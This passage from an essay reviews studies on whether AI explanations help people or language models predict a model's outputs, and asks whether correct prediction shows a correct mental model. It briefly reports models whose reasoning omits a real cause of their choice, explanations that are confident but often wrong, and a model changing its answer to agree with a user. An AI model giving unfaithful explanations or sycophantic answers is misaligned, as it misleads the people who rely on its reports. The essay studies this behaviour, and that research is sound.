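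The target model's general ability can't explain the difference, because Mayne and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 8B, and its explanations produced a normalized gain of 29%. Karvonen and colleagues' choice to run it without step-by-step reasoning probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason step by step, and most of their explanations were among the most useful in the earlier study.

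Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. A patient record has a few named features, so an explanation can identify which ones affected the model's answer, and the follow-up changes one or two of them. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could have affected the answer, and the explanation may not mention the phrase that the researcher edits. Mayne and colleagues' results fit this account, since the normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell when they allowed follow-ups to differ in more features.

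The test was probably also harder because Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising outputs, many of them mistakes, and a model that has misread a prompt is unlikely to describe the misreading. Even ordinary choices can have causes that a model's reasoning omits. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen 3 8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

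Even without an explanation, the predictors also had more information, since they saw the target model's full response, while those in Mayne and colleagues' study saw only a yes or no. This left less for the explanation to add, but it can't be the whole reason, because the weakest predictors did improve when Karvonen and colleagues trained the target models to write better explanations. The strongest predictors got worse, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

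The bias towards expecting changes may be another part of the answer. About half of the edits in the August study changed the behaviour, so information that only makes predictors expect fewer changes helps with one half of the items and hurts with the other. One tool that describes a model's internal activity had this effect on Claude Opus 4.8, whose accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did.

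Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the same predictors both sets of questions, with equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers in each. Until someone does, the positive result is evidence only about decisions on short, structured descriptions, not about chatbots' behaviour in general.

### Highlighted sentences and written reasoning

Hong and Roth's second study, from June 2026, used 1,204 pairs of questions about encyclopedia passages to compare several ways of explaining the answers of three small target models. Some explanations were feature attributions put into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", and others were rationales the target model wrote itself. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation of Llama 3's answers added to two predictors' shares of exact matches.

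| Explanation | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Influential sentence and word, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning ranked first with both predictors, but the usefulness of the influential sentence differed between them. With GPT-5 mini, adding one word to that sentence halved the gain, and replacing it with a fluent paraphrase of the same evidence removed nearly all of the gain. A person who learned something from the sentence would probably learn from the paraphrase too. The two predictors made the same prediction on only 14% of items with the paraphrase and 53% with step-by-step reasoning, so one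 could not reliably replace the other.

The large gains may also have arisen because the predictor did not see the passage. Hong and Roth describe the passage as part of the predictor's input, but their published prompts include only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If GPT-5 mini never saw the passage, an explanation that quoted it would supply facts needed to answer the second question. Consistent with this, a randomly chosen sentence raised exact matches by 4.5 points. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included a statement that the passage did not mention such an office. That statement reveals the answer without giving the predictor any information about the target model. The missing passage would also explain why one model's reasoning was almost as useful for predicting the other models.

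Step-by-step reasoning did not have the same advantage in Mayne and colleagues' records. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for users produced a larger gain than the reasoning did. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. In Hong and Roth's study, the reasoning was about 30 to 35 words.

### Training explanations on a predictor's success

A language-model predictor is fast enough to guide training. Hase and Potts planted cues in questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and rewarded the model for reasoning that let a predictor work out what the model would say without the cue. After training, a combined score for detecting a cue's influence and avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. In one example, the model now wrote in its reasoning that it was changing its answer to agree with the user, which would help a human reader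 too.

With more varied follow-up questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the gain came from changes in the model's answers, which became easier to predict without the reasoning.

### The same kinds of question for people and language models

Hong and Roth's first study compares language models with people most directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 predicted answers to the same seven kinds of follow-up question as the human participants did. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker predictor, by an average of 30 to 32 points, depending on the type of explanation. They raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 15 to 16 points and people's by 2.

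Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The language models could reply that they couldn't guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. The table shows the effect for GPT-4.1 when it read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the follow-ups came from GPT-3.5.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that GPT-4.1 answered | 59.1% | 79.9% | 20.8 points |
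| Correct, out of those answered | 82.6% | 86.8% | 4.2 points |
| Correct, out of all questions | 48.8% | 69.3% | 20.5 points |
| Correct, with coin tosses for unanswered questions | 69.3% | 79.4% | 10.1 points |

The explanations mainly made GPT-4.1 willing to answer more questions, and the same was true across the study. The share of questions answered rose by about 32 points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger, while accuracy on those questions rose by only 2 or 3. Replacing the missing answers with coin tosses shrinks the average gains to about 15 and 8 points. The gains would shrink further if the predictors could have guessed better than chance on the questions they declined.

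These figures are approximate because some of the published numbers are inconsistent. In one condition, the weaker predictor is listed as correct on 35.8% of questions, although it answered only 33.2% of them.

Even after this correction, the language models seem to have gained more than people. The rough 95% interval for the human gain is −3 to +7 points. The weaker predictor gained 15 points, well above that range, and the stronger predictor gained 8, just above it. The human participants also saw only 50 of the original questions and GPT-4's explanations alone.

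The language models' individual predictions did not match people's closely either. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people on 60% of the shared items without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 averaged 57% agreement in both rounds. Agreement would be about this high if the models' mistakes were unrelated to people's. If people are right 61% of the time and a language model 84%, which is typical of the questions these models chose to answer, they will agree on 0.61 × 0.84 + 0.39 × 0.16 = 57% of items.

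GPT-4.1's average agreement with people held steady, but its agreement on some types of follow-up changed considerably. When people and GPT-4.1 both saw explanations, agreement rose from 34% to 60% for follow-ups that reversed an assumption and fell from 72% to 52% for those that changed a word such as "all". The same explanations apparently shifted people's predictions and GPT-4.1's in different directions.

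### Evidence that would justify the substitution

Before replacing people with a language model, researchers would need to test both on the same items, with the same information and answer choices, and with and without explanations. Agreement between the two on what an explanation implies is not enough. Chen and colleagues relied on such agreement when they replaced people with GPT-4 on one task, but both had seen the explanations in that comparison, so it could not show whether explanations help GPT-4 and people equally.

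How much evidence a researcher needs before using a language model in place of people depends on the claim. To conclude that one type of explanation is more useful to people than another, the researcher needs to know that the types that most improve the model's predictions also most improve people's. This ranking should match across many types of explanation, including some that mislead. To say that explanations improve people's predictions by 10 points, the researcher also needs to know that the model's improvements are the same size as people's, or differ by a known amount.

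Estimating how much explanations improve people's accuracy to within 3 percentage points requires about 2,000 predictions with explanations and 2,000 without, if accuracy is near 60% and the predictions are independent. Hong and Roth collected 700 of each. Collecting 2,000 of each would take about 80 people per group at 25 predictions per person, far fewer than the thousands of people needed to replace the language models altogether. A smaller study could show people the explanations that misled all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors, along with others that did not, and check whether people make the same mistakes.

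Such a validation would apply only to the predictor and kind of task the researchers tested. A newer model may predict better without explanations and so gain less from them, as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash did, even though the human readers have not changed.

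## Whether correct prediction shows a correct model of the system

Researchers usually run output-prediction tests to find out whether people understand a system, and they treat the score as evidence. Hase and Bansal write that being able to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". Colin and colleagues similarly hold that people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply the rules they have inferred and predict its output correctly.

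Some people correctly predict what a system will do from a wrong idea of how it works, while others know how it works but can't predict what it will do.

### What it means to understand a system

Whether correct prediction shows a correct mental model depends partly on how a mental model is defined. Chen and colleagues define it as a function that takes any input and returns either the output a person expects or "cannot infer". Under this definition, two people who expect the same outputs have the same mental model, whatever they think happens inside the system. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* has a more demanding definition, which includes the person's understanding of what the system contains, how it works and why it works that way.

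Some philosophers think that understanding something means knowing a correct explanation of it, while others think it means being able to work with a representation of it, for example to draw conclusions about new cases. A prediction test measures part of that ability directly, but it provides only indirect evidence about whether someone knows a correct explanation.

Many accounts of understanding hold that a person who understands something grasps what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes Robert Nozick's claim that understanding locates a thing in a "network of possibility". To understand why the hypothetical spam filter blocked the lunch invitation, a person has to know that the filter would have delivered the same message without the word "free". Counterfactual simulation tests this kind of knowledge, whereas in forward simulation a person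 can correctly predict the filter's decision without knowing what would have changed it.

*Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), an essay about computer models in biology, sets a higher standard. It points out that a simulation can reproduce an observation without capturing the mechanism, because many mechanisms can produce the same output. Understanding also requires knowing which components cause the behaviour and what changing them would do. A counterfactual test changes only the input, so it doesn't test whether a person knows this.

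### Right predictions from a wrong model

The National Research Council report uses Young's (1983) term "surrogate" for a model that always gives the same output as the real system but may produce it differently. According to the report, someone with a surrogate may know what to do in a new situation but can't explain why the system behaves as it does.

A rule that blocks every message containing "free" is a very simple surrogate for the spam filter. Because a link alone never earns enough points to block a message, the filter's points system also blocks exactly the messages that contain "free". Someone who believes the filter works by the simple rule will therefore predict every output correctly, without knowing that it has a points system or looks for links.

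No test of the filter's current outputs could distinguish this person from someone who knows the real rule. The difference would appear only if the filter changed. If its developer lowered the threshold to one point, someone who knows the rule could work out that the filter would now block the parcel-fee message because it has a link. The person with the surrogate would have no reason to expect this.

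This person still knows which word the decision depends on and could correctly explain that the lunch invitation would have got through without that word. Hase and Bansal's claim is reasonable here if "why" means which parts of the input matter, but a perfect score doesn't support the claim if "why" means how the filter reaches its decisions.

Young found it very difficult to construct an adequate surrogate even for a pocket calculator, and asked whether people ever have one in mind. Someone with the wrong mechanism in mind is unlikely to predict every output of a complicated system correctly. But a test includes only a few of the possible inputs, so a person can get a perfect score with a model that is wrong about many of the others.

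People can also keep a wrong model for a long time if nothing they do exposes it. The report describes calculator users who pressed the clear key several times when once would do. The display cleared every time, as they expected, which seemed to confirm that the extra presses were necessary. Asking them what the display would show after a single press would have revealed the mistake. In another study, learners used wrong analogies to predict what a simple programmable robot would do, and did not test them until the robot did something unexpected.

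Science 2.0's *Why Greeks Were Theorists* reports the historians Toulmin and Goodfield's argument that the Babylonians made excellent astronomical predictions from careful records and mathematics but could not explain why their predictions worked. The Greeks were preoccupied with explanation and for a long time predicted relatively badly.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone does not show what produces it. He challenged the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything a person types. He imagined an extreme case in which programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list would be enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at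 random and types out the next sentence. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the process with conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

Block's machine would converse as well as a person, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He adds that a person who understands only English could do something similar by memorising replies in Chinese.

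Block's argument is about intelligence, but it applies to prediction tests too. Someone who had memorised all of a classifier's decisions would score 100% without knowing any rule. Memorising them is feasible only for very small systems. If a loan classifier uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about a million (2²⁰) possible applicants. A person who does well on applicants they have never seen must have found some regularity, which is a good reason to keep test items separate from the examples people study, as Hase and Bansal did.

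Block also describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He appears brilliant even though the grandmasters are choosing all the moves. A participant in an online study could do much the same by secretly asking the chatbot each test question and reporting its answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds a related problem, which is that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations they receive.

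*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If something similar were true of people, a thorough enough prediction test would expose anyone who lacked understanding. Such a test would expose someone who had memorised only part of a list, because they would have no answer for other inputs, but it would not expose the person who thinks the spam filter looks only for "free", because their predictions are never wrong.

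### Dennett's three stances

Ordinary prediction rarely involves knowledge of a mechanism. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- The physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics.
- The design stance assumes that the thing will do what its designers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
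- The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will pursue its goals in light of its beliefs. A chess player might expect a computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would cost the computer a rook.

People who predict a chatbot's answer by imagining what a helpful adviser would say are using what Dennett calls the intentional stance. They may often be right without knowing anything about neural networks. Dennett argues that people who reliably predict a system this way have found a real pattern in its behaviour, but he distinguishes having a good strategy from knowing why it works.

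A prediction strategy can also appear to work when it adds nothing. Dennett gives the example of treating a lectern as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. Researchers compare people's scores with those of baseline strategies for the same reason.

A good predictive model can stop working when conditions change. Dennett points out that the design stance is no use for predicting the alarm clock if someone fills it with liquid helium, because nobody designed it for that. Under ordinary conditions, a person who knows only what the clock is for may predict it as well as a person who knows its parts, and a test would then give them the same score.

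Dennett also argues that perfect prediction can miss a real pattern. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares. They miss the pattern if they don't realise that countless other movements would have placed the same order. A person who knows only that someone is ordering shares can predict much less, but understands something about the event that the Martians don't.

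### Knowing the rule but missing the output

A person who understands a system can still score low on a prediction test. Suppose a lender publishes a formula with 20 steps of arithmetic, and an applicant knows it perfectly but has to work it out in their head. If they get each step right 98% of the time, they will complete all 20 without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Some mistakes won't change the predicted decision, but when an application is near the cut-off, they often will. Someone with a rough rule of thumb might predict the decisions just as well.

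In the apartment experiments, people who could see all eight coefficients probably also made some of their errors because the arithmetic was hard. Giving them pen and paper or a calculator would have separated these errors from those caused by misunderstanding the model.

No practical amount of paper would be enough for a large neural network. Colin and colleagues note that a complete list of a classifier's parameters contains all the information needed to predict its output, but is too complex for a user to understand. They would therefore not say that a person who has the list understands the classifier. An engineer who knows how the network was trained and how it combines its numbers is harder to judge. The engineer can explain a lot about the network, including why it is likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, but may not be able to predict its next output.

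Researchers can give such people credit by asking for less exact predictions. The applicant who makes arithmetic mistakes can still say whether a higher income would help and whether it would matter more than a longer work history. A wrong answer to either question is better evidence of a misunderstanding than a wrong prediction of the final decision. Dennett similarly notes that people can't predict a trader's exact purchases but may be very confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today.

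Someone who understands a language model well may also score badly because its answers vary from run to run.

### Two rules for a loan classifier

A high score on a prediction test may reveal little about whether a person's model of the system is correct. For example, a hypothetical loan classifier approves everyone who earns at least $40,000 a year and rejects everyone else. One person believes it uses this income rule, while another believes it approves homeowners and rejects renters. Both take a test in which they predict its decisions for ten applicants.

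| Applicants | Income | Home | Income rule (correct) | Home rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $40,000 or more | Own | Approve | Approve |
| 6 to 9 | Less than $40,000 | Rent | Reject | Reject |
| 10 | $55,000 | Rent | Approve | Reject |

The person who believes the income rule scores 100% and the person who believes the home rule scores 90%. A researcher who counts 90% or more as evidence of understanding will conclude that both understand the classifier. Only applicant 10 is a diagnostic item. If the researcher had replaced that applicant with another high-income homeowner, both people would have scored 100%.

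Real participants also make careless mistakes. The table shows how likely each result would be if each person gave the opposite of their intended answer 5% of the time.

| Result | Believes the income rule | Believes the home rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 90% or more | 91% | 65% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Gets applicant 10 right | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 |

A score of at least 90% is only slightly more likely from someone who believes the income rule, so it is weak evidence of which rule a person believes. The answer for applicant 10 is much stronger evidence. A perfect score is equally strong, with a ratio of 19 to 1, but only because it requires the right answer for applicant 10.

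A single diagnostic item is still weak evidence, because a person who guesses will get it right half the time. With five such items, the chance of guessing them all correctly falls to about 3%. A person might also answer "approve" for applicant 10 because they think $55,000 is enough to repay a loan, without knowing anything about the classifier. To rule this out, the researcher could add an applicant who earns $90,000 but has never repaid a loan. The classifier ignores repayment history and would approve this applicant, but most people judging for themselves would not.

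A person's prediction for Applicant 10 also doesn't show whether they know the right cut-off. Someone who thinks the classifier requires $50,000 will also predict approval for this applicant, but will be wrong about everyone who earns between $40,000 and $50,000. Each new rival model requires its own test item, one for which that model predicts a different output from the classifier's.

The number of possible rival rules grows quickly with the number of facts about each applicant. With three yes-or-no facts, there are eight kinds of applicant and 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for approving or rejecting them. Testing seven of the eight kinds would still leave two rules that fit the results. With ten facts, there are 1,024 kinds of applicant, and testing ten of them would leave 2¹⁰¹⁴ rules. A researcher can ignore nearly all of these because they are too strange for anyone to believe. But the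 researcher has to decide which rules people might plausibly believe, and the conclusion may be wrong if that list omits a rule someone actually holds.

### Whether users need more than prediction

Some researchers use prediction tests without claiming that passing one shows a correct model of the system. Hong and Roth, for example, treat simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are. A loan applicant who can reliably predict whether a classifier will approve them may not care how it reaches its decisions.

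Economists have had a similar argument since 1953, when Milton Friedman wrote that they should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are. Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, observes that specialists in economic method have said little in favor of Friedman's essay, yet it remains influential.

Kieras and Bovair proposed that a mental model of a device helps users only if they can use it to infer what to do. A superficial model may be enough for this, so relevance to the task matters far more than depth. They noticed that people have strong intuitions both that knowing how a device works must be very valuable and that it is hardly ever useful. Some major makers of word processors left this knowledge out of their manuals, and many people learned to use the machines anyway, although many of their errors seemed to come from not knowing how the machines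 worked.

Their own experiment supports this. The control panel had no accumulators or energy booster. A laboratory computer read the switches and turned the lights on and off. The participants who learned about the phaser bank therefore did better with a false picture of what was inside. But the picture correctly showed how the controls and lights were connected, and that part helped people in the follow-up experiment.

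This is good evidence that a model can be useful without describing the real mechanism, but it doesn't show that every model with a high prediction score is good enough. The home rule predicts nine of the ten loan decisions, but its one wrong prediction would discourage a renter who earns $55,000 from applying for a loan that the classifier would approve.

The relevant knowledge can also include how the system works internally. Someone who only wants to get an email past the spam filter can manage with the surrogate, because they only need to know to avoid "free". A developer considering lowering the threshold needs to know about the points for links, as does an auditor who wants to anticipate what the filter might do after its next update. Kieras and Bovair's argument therefore supports choosing test items according to what a person will need to do with the system, which may include predicting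 how it will behave after a change.

### What the earlier designs reveal about people's models

The earlier studies differ in how much they reveal about what people believed. The table gives the most informative evidence from six of them and another possible explanation for each result.

| Study | Evidence about people's models | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gentner and Gentner | Errors on different circuits, matched with the analogy each person used | Other differences between people who chose different analogies |
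| Kieras and Bovair | Shortcuts that the training had not included | Being quick to decide that the device was broken |
| Hase and Bansal | Correct predictions for new and edited inputs | Any wrong rule that gives the same outputs on those inputs |
| Colin and colleagues | Correct predictions for a classifier known to rely on the background | A rule about something that goes with the background, such as brightness |
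| Dreyfuss and Raux | Lower expectations for questions that people find hard | Having no other information about ChatGPT |
| Chen and colleagues | Inferences from an explanation that matched the model's later answers | Already knowing the correct answers |

Gentner and Gentner's design supports the most specific conclusions, because they worked out in advance which circuits each analogy would make difficult. However, their groups were so small that the results are weak. Hase and Bansal controlled for guessing much better, but none of their controls ensures that an item distinguishes a correct model of the classifier from a wrong one. For example, balancing the classifier's right and wrong outputs doesn't stop people from scoring well with a wrong rule that happens to fit the test items.

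Diagnostic items are easiest to write when the researcher knows the system's rule, as with calculators or the apartment-price model. With a large neural network, a researcher can still start from what people believe and look for easy questions that the AI gets wrong and hard ones that it gets right. The researcher has to run the AI to find these questions, but doesn't need to know how it works.

Errors can reveal a wrong model that the researcher had not thought of. If many people make the same mistakes on the same items, they probably share a belief, while careless mistakes should be more scattered. For devices with few states, the National Research Council report describes a more systematic approach, suggested by Olson (1987). The researcher draws a network of every state the device can be in and every action that leads from one to another, then compares it with the network the user knows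 to find what the user has yet to learn. This would not work for a chatbot, which can receive an unlimited variety of prompts.

Testing people on a new kind of input shows how far their model extends. For example, someone who learned the loan classifier's behaviour from salaried applicants could be asked to predict its decisions for students or retired people. Success would make it less likely that the person was relying on a memorised list or a narrow rule of thumb, but they could still be using a surrogate, since a surrogate also works in new situations. Failure is ambiguous too, because the person may have a sound model of how the classifier treats salaried applicants but no information about how it treats the others.

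Confidence ratings help separate beliefs from guesses. Someone who is certain that the classifier will reject applicant 10 probably believes the home rule or something like it, while someone who gives the same answer with no confidence may have no rule. But confidence is not evidence that the belief is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential argument by the philosopher Henk de Regt that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding.

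People can state the rule they used in a written reason, though they may invent the reason after making the prediction. A researcher can check a reason by turning it into another test item. If someone says that the classifier will approve applicant 3 "because she owns her home", the researcher can ask what it would do if she had the same income but rented. Someone who relies on the home rule should now predict a rejection. If they still predict an approval, they probably didn't base their first prediction on the reason they gave.
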